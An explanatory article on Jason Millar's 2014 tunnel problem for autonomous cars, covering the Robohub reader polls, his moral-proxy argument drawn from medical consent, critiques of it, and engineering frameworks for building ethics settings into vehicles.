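# Jason Millar, the tunnel problem and ethics settings for autonomous vehicles

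## What is the tunnel problem, and what did the 2014 reader poll find?

The tunnel problem is a thought experiment that Jason Millar, a Canadian engineer and philosopher, published in 2014. An autonomous car must either hit a child who has fallen at the entrance to a tunnel or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar cared less about which death is worse than about who has the right to decide: the car's designers, the passenger, or lawmakers.

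Millar earned a degree in engineering physics and worked as an engineer for several years before turning to philosophy full time, according to the University of Ottawa's *Jason Millar*. He was a doctoral candidate at Queen's University in Ontario when the tunnel problem appeared. He is now an associate professor in Ottawa's engineering faculty and holds a Canada Research Chair in the ethical engineering of robotics and artificial intelligence, a post he confirmed in *Season 8 Episode 3* of the PolCommTech podcast (October 2026). He also directs the Canadian Robotics and AI Ethical Design Lab (CRAiEDL). The lab develops concepts, frameworks and tools for students, companies and policymakers who design or govern robots and AI systems, according to the university's *Canadian Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Ethical Design Lab*.

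### The case and its two questions

The tunnel problem adapts the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers change the details to see which principle, if any, explains why people's judgments differ between versions.

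Millar published his variant, the tunnel problem, on 11 June 2014 in *An ethical dilemma*, an article for the robotics website Robohub. You are riding in an autonomous car that is fast approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child tries to run across the road just in front of the entrance but trips and falls in the center of the lane. The car can "hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall on either side", which kills you. How should the car react?

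One person dies either way, so the number of deaths, which matters a great deal in trolley cases, can't decide between the options. The passenger is also one of the two people who may die, whereas the bystander in a trolley case is in no danger. And the software carries out an instruction that someone set long before the child stepped into the road.

Such an instruction is an ethics setting, a feature of a vehicle's programming that fixes how it trades one person's interests against another's. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, apply the term to autonomous weapons as well as vehicles, and call a setting customizable when the user chooses it. A setting that a vehicle's owner or passenger chooses is a personal ethics setting. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State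 University who thinks such settings are a bad idea, described how customers might use them in *Here's a terrible idea* (2014). One buyer might set the car to value his life above all others, another might have it weigh all lives equally and keep total harm low, and a third might want to limit her own legal costs.

Millar used the tunnel problem to ask how programmers should make a car react in difficult ethical situations, and who should decide how it reacts. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since a person could be certain that the car ought to swerve and still hold that only the passenger may order it to. Millar thought that neither question could get a legitimate answer without the other. In *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?*, a shorter version for the news site The Conversation, he called the question of who should decide the more interesting one.

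By mid-2014 the press had covered the "how" question at length, but Millar noted "surprisingly little debate" about the "who" question. He suspected that people skip it because it seems obvious that designers, who program the car, should make the choice. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (2016), he traced this assumption to the wide authority that society customarily grants engineers over what they design. He replied that the technical ability to build an outcome into a car does not give designers the authority to impose it on everyone who rides in one, much as a doctor's skill does not give the doctor the right to choose for the patient.

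### The Robohub poll

Robohub's readers could answer both questions in a poll. The Open Roboethics initiative, which the roboticist AJung Moon founded in 2012 to study public opinion on the ethics of robots, posted an open invitation to vote on the site on 10 June 2014, and Millar's article linked to the poll the next day. Moon, Millar and three colleagues published the results on 23 June in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* The respondents were 93 men and 20 women, and 43% of them were between 25 and 34 years old. So Millar helped analyze a poll on his own thought experiment, and he later became a director of the initiative's successor, the Open Roboethics Institute, according to its *About Us* page.

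The poll added the detail that the respondent is the car's only passenger. 64% of respondents wanted the car to continue straight and kill the child, and 36% wanted it to swerve and kill the passenger. Moon and colleagues had expected most people to find the choice hard, but about 48% called it easy, 28% moderately difficult and 24% difficult. The share who found it easy was similar in both groups, at 47% of those who would go straight and about 51% of those who would swerve.

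*My (autonomous) car, my safety*, published a week later, reported the respondents' reasons. Among people who would continue straight, the most common reason (32%) was that the child was at fault for being somewhere so dangerous. Another 20% held that a car should always put its passenger first, some of them because they had paid for it. One wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." A further 13% preferred their own lives to other people's, and another 13% argued that if cars did not protect their passengers, fewer people would buy them and society would lose a technology that prevents crashes. Finally, 5% thought an adult's life was worth more economically than a child's.

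Of the respondents who would swerve, 36% gave the most common reason, an altruistic one, that they would put a child's life before their own. Some 14% cited the years the child had left to live, and another 14% thought the car should do what a human driver would do, which they took to be swerving. Another 11% cited guilt at surviving, and 11% thought that anyone who gets into a car accepts the risk that comes with it.

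Some of these respondents did not accept the terms of the case. Several of the altruists thought an adult inside a car had a fair chance of surviving the wall, although the scenario makes death certain. Another 14% of the swervers gave no reason for their choice and objected that the car should have slowed down in time. The 36% therefore probably overstates how many readers were ready to die for the child. Millar's 2014 wording did not say whether the car could brake in time. When he restated the case in his 2016 paper, with a passenger named Sarah, he specified that it could not.

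The poll's question was also ambiguous. "How should the car react?" can mean "what do you want your own car to do?" or "what should every such car do?", and respondents answered both versions. Readers who wanted to stay alive were stating a preference about their own car, while those who worried about sales were proposing a rule for all such cars. This matters for Millar because a personal ethics setting would collect the first kind of answer, but a law would need the second.

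Asked who should determine the car's response, 44% of respondents chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers, and 12% the manufacturer or designer. Of the reasons for choosing the passenger, 55% were that a person should be free to make such a life-or-death decision. Others were distrust of the technology (14%), the fact that the passenger is the one most affected (12%), and ownership (10%). One respondent observed that if manufacturers built different values into their cars, buyers would still be making a moral choice when they picked one car over another.

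Respondents who preferred lawmakers said that lawmakers would be more impartial than passengers or manufacturers (30%), that they have democratic legitimacy (27%), or that cars need one standard set of rules to behave consistently (27%). Those who preferred manufacturers mostly cited expertise (63%), though 13% chose them because they would never trust a lawmaker. Millar told Stokes (2014), in *The ethics of driverless cars*, that it "really surprised" him that so many people would trust politicians with a life-and-death matter. He added that some respondents wanted predictable behavior on the road, while others just wanted someone else to make the decision.

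All the respondents who chose lawmakers were 44 or younger. This may not reflect a generational divide, because the group aged 45 or over was probably small. If it had seven members, each with a one-in-three chance of choosing lawmakers, there would be about a 6% chance that none of them did.

### What 113 readers can show

For a random sample of 113 people, a result of 64% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 113), or about 9 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 73%. The lead of passengers over lawmakers is much less certain. The margin of error on the difference between 44% and 33% is about 16 points, larger than the 11-point gap itself, so a second sample could easily put lawmakers ahead. The 12% who chose manufacturers or designers amount to about 14 people, and each reason attributed to that group comes from a handful of answers.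 Still, chance in a random sample would be unlikely to produce such a wide gap between that option and the other two.

But Robohub's readers chose whether to take part, so the sample was not random. People who follow robotics news and feel strongly about the question may differ from everyone else in ways that no formula captures. More than four in five participants were men. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, has called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample misleading, as Langer (2026) reminded its annual conference. Since 2015 its code has allowed pollsters to report precision for such samples if they describe the statistical model behind the figure and how they validated its assumptions, according to AAPOR (2016). Moon and colleagues reported neither such a model nor any margins. The 9 points are best read as the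 minimum imprecision the poll would have had even under ideal conditions.

Millar's article could also have influenced readers who reached the poll through it. Millar linked to the poll just after telling readers that the "who" question was neglected and as important as the "how", and just before arguing against leaving the decision to designers. Anyone who finished the article before voting had read several hundred words on why designers should not choose. We don't know how many did so, but the low vote for designers is the result this would most likely have affected.

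Moon and colleagues asked the poll's respondents to imagine being the passenger, never the child's parent. A commenter on *The Tunnel Problem*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, pointed out that the case always involved a second party with a stake in the car's programming, and that parents would almost certainly put their child first. If half the respondents had been asked to imagine being the parent at the roadside, the poll might well have found less support for going straight and for letting the passenger decide.

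The results show that both outcomes had sincere defenders, many of whom found the question easy, and that they reasoned from starting points as different as fault, ownership, altruism and the number of years left to live. This gives some support to Millar's view that the case has no obvious right answer for designers to install. The poll does not measure what the public wants. Researchers have since put similar dilemmas to far larger groups, including in the "moral machine" study that the Californian broadcaster KQED covered.

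Millar has sometimes claimed more than the poll figures support. In the 2016 paper he wrote that the initiative had asked whether engineers had the moral authority to decide, and that 77% answered "No". The published question was who should determine the car's response, and 77% is the sum of the votes for passengers and lawmakers. Respondents could prefer either of those without denying that engineers had any authority. In The Conversation he took the poll to suggest that designers who assume moral authority risk making less trustworthy technology, but respondents who wanted someone else to decide might still trust a car whose designers had done so. His argument does not depend on the poll, however. The 2016 paper also warns designers against reading too much into such polls, and a note in it adds that even if 99% of users preferred to sacrifice the child, designers would have no authority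 to hard-code that outcome.

### Helmets, SUVs and chance

A month later the initiative ran another poll, which asked only about victims outside the car. It drew on an article in WIRED by Lin, who had argued that a car programmed to collide with one kind of object rather than another resembles a targeting system. In one question, a crash is unavoidable and the car can hit either a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so hitting that rider would probably do less harm, but it would also punish the person who took the precaution. A parallel question replaced the riders with an SUV and a compact car. Moon and two colleagues reported the results, without a sample size, in *Autonomous car poll* (2014).

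| Preferred behavior | Two motorcyclists | SUV or compact car |
|---|---|---|
| Brake and do nothing else | 45% | 37% |
| Car should be unable to detect the difference | 30% | 25% |
| Hit the better protected (helmeted rider, SUV) | 2% | 20% |
| Hit the less protected (rider without helmet, compact car) | 10% | 3% |
| Choose with a random number generator | 3% | not reported |

Moon and colleagues concluded that readers preferred random chance to an informed choice of victim. In the helmet case, they reached 48% by adding the 45% who would only brake to the 3% who wanted a random number. Including the 30% who would deny the car the information altogether, 78% were against using sensor data about the riders. The 78% total is more reliable than the 48%, because some of the 45% may have chosen braking hard in a straight line as what an ordinary driver might do, not because they preferred chance.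 Only 3% explicitly asked for a random choice. Lin had also seen a legal difficulty with discarding information. A manufacturer might be liable if its car held data that could have saved a life and failed to use it, so the car may have to avoid collecting the data.

The SUV question drew ten times as much support for hitting the better protected party as the helmet question did. Moon and colleagues suggested that wearing a helmet gives someone a moral claim that driving a large car does not. Most respondents were still unwilling to let cars act on such claims directly, with 70% rejecting and 20% accepting a rule that a car should always hit people who break traffic laws rather than those who obey them.

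When asked for a general rule, 52% of respondents favored minimizing overall harm to pedestrians and passengers alike. Yet only 2% would hit the helmeted rider, which that rule would usually require. The answers also contrast with the tunnel poll, where 64% chose to save the passenger at the child's expense. On the general question, only 13% wanted to reduce harm to passengers at the expense of pedestrians, and 20% wanted the reverse. Moon and colleagues found this contrast surprising and did not explain it. Different readers may have answered the two polls, and the general question allowed a compromise, spreading the harm, that the tunnel case rules out. The general question also didn't ask readers to imagine themselves as the passenger.

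## Why does Millar say designers should not decide for the driver?

Millar compares designers with doctors as part of a longer argument that a designer who fixes a car's response to the tunnel problem makes a decision that belongs to the person in the car. In *Proxy Prudence*, a paper for the We Robot conference in April 2014, he proposed asking on whose behalf a robot was acting when it harmed someone, and on whose behalf it should have been acting. A month later, in Chicago, he presented a first version of *Technology as moral proxy* (2014), where he urged engineers to use such questions to avoid paternalism in their designs. The full article, *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), appeared in an engineering magazine in June 2015. His doctoral thesis, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics*, followed that October.

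### Can a device answer a moral question?

Millar argues that the way someone built or set a device can settle a moral question that comes up during use. The device then provides a "material answer" to the question, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. He therefore rejects technological neutrality, the view that devices are mere tools and so only the people who design and use them can be the subject of moral analysis. He thinks this view gives rise to trite statements such as "guns don't kill people, people kill people".

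Millar only partly disagrees with the view that technology is morally neutral. He doesn't blame devices, and he traces every setting back to the person who chose it. A defender of neutrality could accept both points and add that any fault lies with the designer. Millar's argument about cars requires only that a setting can carry out someone's moral decision.

### Proxies and consent in medicine

In medicine, a moral proxy is someone, often a relative, who decides for a patient who can't. Courts in Canada and the United States expect proxies to act in the patient's best interests, which Millar explains as what the patient would choose if able to judge soundly. An ideal proxy therefore passes on the patient's wishes rather than making a decision. Real proxies seldom know those wishes fully, and they have to keep their own preferences out of the decision.

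Millar illustrates the difficulty with *Re S.D.*, a Canadian case about a severely disabled seven-year-old boy. His parents refused a routine operation to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain, because they believed it would only prolong a life of suffering. The child welfare service went to court on the boy's behalf. The main question was whether the parents had separated their own interests from their son's. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that their refusal was not in his best interests.

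The case also exposes a gap in Millar's ideal. The boy had probably never formed a view about such surgery, so his parents had no wishes to pass on. Bioethicists usually distinguish substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, from best interests, which means choosing what would be good for a patient whose wishes nobody can know. Millar conflates the two, but this does little harm to his argument about competent adults in cars, who can say in advance what they want. A personal ethics setting would record those wishes, so it would work more like a living will than like a relative deciding at the bedside.

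For much of the twentieth century, doctors commonly made deeply personal choices for competent patients, lied to them as a matter of principle and sometimes acted against their stated wishes. Medicine now calls this paternalism and has replaced it with informed consent. Doctors offer the options and explain the risks, and the patient chooses, even when the doctor thinks one option is clearly best. Millar gives four conditions for informed consent. The patient must be capable of understanding what the choice involves, choose without pressure, have a reasonably full set of options, and be free to change the decision at any time.

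### Jane's defibrillator

Millar's main example is Jane, a fictional patient based on first-person accounts. After a heart attack, her cardiologist recommended an implanted cardiac defibrillator (ICD), a small device that monitors the heartbeat and delivers shocks when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Three uneventful years later, Jane felt lightheaded in a meeting and then felt a jolt like a horse's kick. The device delivered seven series of shocks. Her doctors told her it had worked perfectly and saved her life.

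Without the ICD, Jane would have needed paramedics to try to restart her heart, and they could have honored a do-not-resuscitate order if she had one. The ICD replaces both their decision to attempt resuscitation and the attempt itself. While it is on, it shocks Jane whenever her heart rhythm calls for it. Turning it off prevents those shocks, as a do-not-resuscitate order would. Setting the switch is therefore a decision about resuscitation, and Millar concludes that designers have an ethical duty to include one.

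Even when a device can be switched off, the question of who may do so remains. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* describes Jane, who is dying of pancreatic cancer and wants her implanted defibrillator (ICD) turned off so that it will not shock her painfully in her last moments. Her medical team agrees not to perform CPR, but the physician in charge of the ICD refuses to deactivate it because he or she considers that a kind of assisted suicide. The ICD may therefore still try to revive her against her wishes. Millar's analysis is that it now acts on her physician's behalf instead of hers.

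Millar wants patients to control such settings as directly as is reasonable. He objects to unexplained defaults because a patient who accepts one hands over a moral decision without knowing it. If she had to activate certain modes herself, she would be more likely to give informed consent.

Clinical ethicists commonly group ICDs with ventilators and dialysis machines as life-sustaining treatments, and weigh the benefits and burdens from the patient's point of view. That favors Jane over her physician. But treating an ICD as resuscitation can count against a patient. James Kirkpatrick, a cardiologist at the University of Pennsylvania whose team interviewed 60 patients with ICDs, explained why to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2014). Some people argue that doctors may withhold futile CPR even from a patient who wants it. If an ICD is resuscitation, doctors could use the same argument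 to switch it off against the patient's wishes. Medicine gives patients more authority to refuse an intervention than to demand one, and that difference matters in the tunnel problem.

### Two objections Millar answers

Millar defends treating an ICD as a proxy against the possible objection that a thing can't be one. He argues that human proxies fail when bias or emotion leads them away from what the patient would want, and that a well-designed device, which has neither, might come closer to the ideal. He adds that engineers can see how a device affects people morally by treating it *as if* it were a proxy, without deciding what kind of entity it is. In his thesis, Millar calls the technological moral proxy a "useful metaphor" through which designers can borrow norms from bioethics. This is a fair reply, but those norms carry over only where the cases are alike in the relevant ways, so Millar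 still has to show that a passenger's position resembles Jane's.

The other objection is that a switch would be unsafe, because patients might turn off their ICDs by accident, in haste or while confused. Millar agrees that designers must guard against accidents. He also grants that restricted access might result from careful consultation between lawyers, ethicists, doctors and patients. But he thinks the objection tends to assume, as medical paternalism does, that patients decide badly. Preventing an accident is different from blocking a competent person's deliberate choice. His reply is convincing in Jane's case because she is the one who would suffer from a bad choice.

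### From Jane to Steve

Millar then puts a man named Steve in the tunnel problem. Suppose Google's engineers have programmed the car to protect Steve whenever it is not legally at fault. The car goes straight and kills the child. Steve might have thought himself morally obliged to risk his own life for a child, in which case the car has acted for Google and against his convictions. Millar concludes that owners or passengers should choose the setting, after learning what it could lead to. His argument has five steps:

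1. A car's ethics setting answers a moral question in advance.
2. The car acts as a moral proxy for whoever chose that setting.
3. When a moral question concerns a competent person's own life, that person should decide it.
4. Steve's life is at risk in the tunnel, so the decision is his.
5. A designer who fixes the setting without asking Steve therefore treats him paternalistically.

Steve's case is closest to Jane's when he wants the car to swerve, because he, like her, is refusing something that would keep him alive. Most respondents to the Robohub poll wanted the opposite setting, under which the car saves its passenger by killing someone else. No patient has a comparable right, so even if Millar is correct about everything in Jane's case, the analogy supports Steve's right to sacrifice himself but gives little support to a right to sacrifice the child.

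Paternalism also isn't the obvious complaint against a car that always swerves. Paternalism usually means interfering with people for their own good, as doctors did when they lied to their patients. A designer who makes every car swerve protects the child at Steve's expense. Steve may well object, but he can't complain that the designer claims to know what is best for him.

### The child consented to nothing

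The commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog who pointed to the child's stake in the programming also argued that the analogy with informed consent fails because of it. The commenter proposed a different analogy, in which two patients need the same donor organ to live and the doctors let one of them decide who gets it. Most people in that position would choose themselves. The commenter concluded that a decision about two people's lives can't be left to one of them and needs government regulation.

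Millar's texts contain no direct answer. His 2015 article gives the decision to Steve, the driver, because "his life, not the life of the manufacturer, is directly at risk". That is a good reason for Steve to decide rather than Google, but the child's life is also at risk. Millar mentions that a setting may endanger "the lives of others", but he treats this as something to tell the user, not as a limit on the user's choice. In his Robohub article, he described the tunnel as an end-of-life decision for the driver and compared it to refusing chemotherapy or CPR. The medical rule he gave there leaves a decision to the individual for whom it has direct moral implications, and the child fits that description as well as the driver does.

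Millar came closest to an answer in the 2016 paper, where he introduced the term "moral users" for everyone whose moral landscape a technology affects. He applied it to Jane's partner, who helps her with hard choices about the ICD, and to the doctors and paramedics who may have to deal with it. The child in the tunnel and the child's parents would surely qualify too, but Millar did not apply the term to them. If he had, Steve would have been one of several people with a claim to be heard.

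A defender of Millar could say that nobody can consult the child, because nobody knows in advance which child it will be. Human drivers already make such choices when they swerve or fail to, and few people think a manufacturer should make those choices for them. But a driver in an emergency reacts within a second or so, while Steve would choose his setting with time to think. Lin has pointed out that any injury the setting foreseeably causes may then be premeditated. Lawmakers can also represent pedestrians in general, even though nobody can consult this particular child.

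Millar's belief that the tunnel problem has no right answer doesn't fill the gap in his argument either. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he calls it a hard case, in which each option is better in some respects and neither is better overall. If so, it matters even more that the procedure for deciding is fair, and a procedure that consults only one of the two people at risk seems unfair.

Millar accepts some limits on what a passenger may choose. The philosopher Roger Crisp, writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, reported that Millar thought it would be absurd to allow a car that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp wondered why personal convictions should count only within a certain range if there is no right answer. He found it simpler to suppose that there is a right answer but we don't know what it is. Individuals might then choose among the plausible answers, as Millar wants, though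 for a different reason.

Crisp then suggested that the uncertainty might favor the child. Many people would call driving on an unjust killing, while few would say that a driver who swerves and dies has done wrong. Swerving is therefore less likely to be wrong, and other things being equal, cars should kill their users before they kill innocent people in the road. Lin reached a similar view for a different reason in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, where he suggested that whoever introduces a new risk, such as a robot car, should perhaps bear most of it. Another commenter replied to Crisp that we approve of the driver's sacrifice because it is voluntary, and that few of us would approve of forcing it on someone. I find that objection strong, but it supports only the part of Millar's case that was already secure, which is that passengers should be free to give up their own lives.

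In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the underlying difficulty that it is often unclear for whom an artificial agent should act. The candidates include individual users, as well as designers and regulators, who can control many machines at once. Thoma cites Millar for the idea of a moral proxy and then examines the usual argument for personal ethics settings, which is that a mandatory setting would be paternalistic. She argues that imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs. The charge of paternalism therefore can't show that the decision belongs to Steve, because it already assumes that it does. The fourth step of Millar's argument has to establish this, and it rests on a comparison between Steve and Google that leaves out the child.

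Thoma also describes a way to defend personal settings without that assumption. Where reasonable people disagree, governments and companies arguably should not impose one view, and they can stay neutral by leaving certain decisions to individuals. This argument fits Millar's view that reasonable people will disagree about the tunnel problem. But neutrality can also mean looking for rules everyone could accept from their own point of view, and a pedestrian might not accept a rule that lets each passenger choose.

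### What if the car does what Steve wants?

Millar also holds that keeping Steve out of the decision is *always* paternalistic, even if the programming matches his wishes. This is quite plausible in medicine. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the patient would have said yes, because consent protects a person's authority over the decision as well as the result.

The claim is hard to reconcile with Millar's ideal proxy, who makes no decision and only passes on what the patient wants. A car that does exactly what Steve wants seems to meet that standard. Millar could answer that a proxy has to act as it does *because* the person wants it, so an accidental match isn't enough. But designers might survey their customers carefully and build in the values they find. Millar would still consider such a car Google's proxy. Thoma would regard it as acting on its users' behalf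 even if they can't adjust it, though she thinks the designers might then keep most of the responsibility.

The claim is harder to defend if manufacturers disclose their cars' settings. Suppose they sold cars with different fixed settings and explained them clearly, and Steve bought a car whose setting he agreed with. He would have understood the choice, made it freely and had several options. Only Millar's fourth condition would fail, since Steve could not change his mind without replacing his car. That would weaken his consent, but he would still have had a substantial say.

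Millar accepts that some paternalism is harmless. For example, once a patient has consented to a course of intensive care, a nurse may choose and give many of the drugs without asking again. In a form he drafted for designers, printed with the 2016 paper, Millar counts it as paternalism whenever one person decides what is best for another, which includes much ordinary engineering. Calling a fixed setting paternalistic therefore doesn't settle whether designers must change it. Millar needs a further test, based on how serious the matter is, to determine when designers should ask the driver.

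### Owners and passengers

Millar gives the choice to "owners (or passengers)", as if it mattered little which. Jane in effect owns her ICD and is also the person it shocks. But a car's owner may be at home while someone else rides in it, and a taxi company has no life at risk. If Steve should decide because his life is at risk, then an absent owner has no better claim to decide than Google. The choice would belong to whoever is in the car, and a passenger would need to make it, or at least confirm it, before each trip.

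Two passengers may also disagree, and neither can consent to the other's death. If one is a child, a parent would have to act as proxy under the best-interests standard that the court applied in *Re S.D.* That parent could hardly choose the wall, even if he or she would choose it when alone in the car.

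## Which choices need the user's say, and how could engineers build that in?

Millar would leave only "certain deeply personal moral questions" to drivers, as he wrote in an article for The Conversation that Quartz also ran as *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child*. He concedes that asking drivers about every ethically loaded choice would hinder useful technology. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, he says the objection he hears most often is that his proposals are too onerous, and that companies could carry on as they are and let the market decide which products succeed. He replies that machines that make moral decisions for people are new and require extra work, which should result in products people accept.

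### The proportional test

To decide which choices need the user's say, Millar borrows a rule from medicine. Canadian research ethics boards review a study more closely the more it could harm participants, so a survey about sleep gets a lighter review than a trial of a new drug. Millar similarly wants the risk a feature poses to users to determine how closely the design team examines it and how much the design must do to protect users. He counts lost autonomy as a harm, along with physical and psychological injury.

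Users have the strongest claim to a say when a decision has direct and significant moral implications for them and the established norms of the setting call for their input. This can be true even when nobody is in danger. In one of Millar's hypothetical examples, Jibo, a talking home robot, tries to help its owner's love life by telling his date some of his most sensitive stories while he cooks in the next room. People normally decide for themselves who hears such stories.

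The test combines how serious a choice is with how personal it is, but a choice can be serious without being personal. The strength of a car's emergency braking is a matter of life and death, yet few people would expect to set it themselves. The tunnel problem is also a matter of life and death, but it is only partly personal because the child's life is at stake too. Millar's rule, which measures risk to users, is a good reason to examine the tunnel problem closely, but a danger to someone outside the car may be a reason to give the passenger less control.

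### A form for design teams

The 2016 paper turns the test into a form with 12 sections. After stating its purpose, the form lists four principles from a proposed code of ethics for human–robot interaction, covering emotional needs, transparency, trustworthy design and informed consent. The team then describes the robot, a situation in which someone uses it, and the feature that causes the problem. Next come the designer's reasons for limiting the user's control, the harms and benefits to the user, and the interests of anyone else affected. The team also has to imagine a human doing the robot's job and write down how much say people normally have in that relationship. Only then does it consider four general responses:

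1. Tell the user little, and let designers, experts or policymakers decide.
2. Tell the user in detail how the feature behaves, but let designers, experts or policymakers decide.
3. Tell the user in detail, and let the user choose the setting in consultation with experts.
4. Tell the user in detail, and let the user choose or override the setting alone.

The last two sections ask about technical limits and for a reasoned list of acceptable designs.

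Millar fills in the form for Mia, an alcoholic with a broken pelvis who has left the hospital early because a rented care robot can look after her. The robot decides she has drunk enough and refuses to bring more. Its designers fear injuries and lawsuits. Millar thinks the robot is more like a home caregiver than a hospital nurse, and a home caregiver would not normally ration her drinks. He accepts the third or fourth response, with a safeguard. The robot could set Mia a task about as demanding as getting up to fetch a drink, and refuse to serve her if she failed.

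Millar's reasoning is weakest on the risk of another fall. He discounts it because Mia could hurt herself while drunk with or without the robot. But without the robot she would still be in the hospital, and with a broken pelvis she could hardly fetch the drinks herself, so the robot adds to the danger. Another team could fill in the same form and reach a stricter answer. Millar expects such variation, which also occurs when ethics boards review research, and says that using the form well takes training and experience.

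The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe and a colleague had argued that engineers with a little training can't match professional ethicists, so companies should put ethicists on their design teams. Millar prefers that ethicists handle the hardest cases and write standard procedures for common ones, such as who may operate the off switch on an implant, and that engineers apply those procedures. Some mistakes would get through, which he accepts where the harm is minor.

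Although the paper opens with the tunnel problem, Millar does not apply the form to it. The child would belong in the section on other stakeholders, where the team identifies their reasons for limiting the user's autonomy and consults them if possible. The form therefore has a place for the child, whom the analogy with informed consent leaves out, but the child would appear there as a reason to restrict the passenger's choice. A team might well stop at the second response.

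*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) also considers that response likely for cars. The paper suggests that owners of care robots might choose among a few presets, such as more or less privacy, while the law might fix a car's ethics settings. Users would still need to understand how the car behaves, especially if they have to take over when the software can't handle a situation. The paper warns that a laborious introduction may be impractical and that many people will keep whatever default they get. The default would then settle the matter for them, which Millar wanted to avoid.

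Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), engineers at the University of Sheffield, proposed presets for unavoidable collisions. They defined eight ethical concerns and ranked them differently for each of six ethical theories, so each theory produces its own setting. If drivers had to choose among these settings, many would need help understanding how the car would behave under each one. Millar's third response, in which users choose with expert advice, would suit this decision better than having them choose on a screen at the dealership.

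Millar returned to cars in "Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles", his chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), edited by Patrick Lin, Ryan Jenkins and Keith Abney. He defines ethics settings and explains how engineers embed them in technology. He surveys both the settings already in vehicles and those that autonomous vehicles might have, so his account covers ordinary driving as well as fatal dilemmas. After discussing the ethical considerations that each kind raises, he poses three questions that designers of such settings must answer and offers practical guidance on them. Anđelić's review of the book summarises his conclusion as allowing robots to make some decisions while users guide the important ones.

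### Do cars ever face a tunnel?

Some critics think that fatal dilemmas are the wrong place to start. In *The folly of trolleys*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Roff (2018) argued that trolley cases misdescribe how autonomous vehicles make decisions. A car never has exact information about its surroundings, because its sensors have limited range, other objects block their view, and the scene changes while the computer is still processing it.

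Roff expects many cars to rely on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making a series of choices with incomplete information. The car's "belief" is a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross. A policy links each belief to an action, such as braking gently. Engineers specify rewards and penalties, and the best policy has the highest expected total, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the car observes the result, updates its belief and chooses again.

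The tunnel problem has one choice and two certain results, so it fits this model badly. Roff adds that a learning system would have to practice such a case hundreds or perhaps thousands of times, and someone would first have to specify which outcome was right. She mentions researchers who let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it would learn to navigate. Nobody could train a car this way on real roads to choose whom to hit, and training it in a simulation would still require the moral answer that the training was supposed to produce.

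Lin had defended trolley cases as a way to isolate and test assumptions, even if such crashes are rare. One could happen if a bus veered into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge and left the car no harmless way out. But Roff's main point holds, because a case can be possible and useful for testing principles but still be a poor guide to what engineers spend their time deciding.

Roff's criticism applies most strongly to the idea that a programmer could simply tell the car to swerve for children. It applies less to Millar's question about who should decide, since somebody has to choose the rewards and penalties, and Roff herself wants engineers to explain the objectives they give their systems. But it weakens his answer, because his comparison with refusing CPR fits much less well if the usual choice is between slightly different risks to several people.

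### A crosswalk at 25 mph

Millar later worked with engineers at Stanford University on *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020), which describes such a choice. A car is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a road with a 25 mph limit, and a pedestrian standing at the edge has a 20% probability of stepping out. The choice is what the car should do.

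At 25 mph the car covers about 37 feet a second and will reach the crosswalk in 2.7 seconds. It has plenty of room to stop if the pedestrian steps out now, but the pedestrian may step out later, when the car is too close to stop. The table shows what slowing down would change, assuming half a second before the brakes act and then hard braking on a dry road (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity).

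| Speed | Time to cover 100 feet | Distance needed to stop | Energy in a collision without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 2.7 seconds | 48 feet | 100% |
| 20 mph | 3.4 seconds | 34 feet | 64% |
| 15 mph | 4.5 seconds | 22 feet | 36% |

Driving at 15 mph delays the passenger by just under two seconds, but it more than halves the stretch of road in which the car could no longer stop and makes any collision far less violent. Stopping would protect the pedestrian even better, but four times out of five the pedestrian would not have stepped out. The passenger would lose more time, and a sudden stop could cause a crash with the car behind. Choosing a speed therefore means weighing the pedestrian's safety against the passenger's time and comfort and the interests of other drivers.

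Under a simple rule, the car should slow down when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the probability that the pedestrian steps out, *H* is the harm that slowing down would then prevent on average, and *D* is how bad the delay is. If engineers make the car slow down only when *p* is above 20%, they are treating the prevented harm as five times as bad as the delay. With a 1% threshold, they are treating it as 100 times as bad. Whoever chooses the threshold is choosing an ethics setting, even if the team thinks of it as tuning.

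Some of the same engineers had already worked on a similar problem. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues used a POMDP, the kind of model Roff describes, to represent a crosswalk that the car's sensors could not fully observe. They computed a policy that adjusts the car's acceleration according to the estimated probability that someone is crossing, and tested it on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Engineers can therefore build ethical tradeoffs into a car's software without starting from a scenario in which someone is certain to die.

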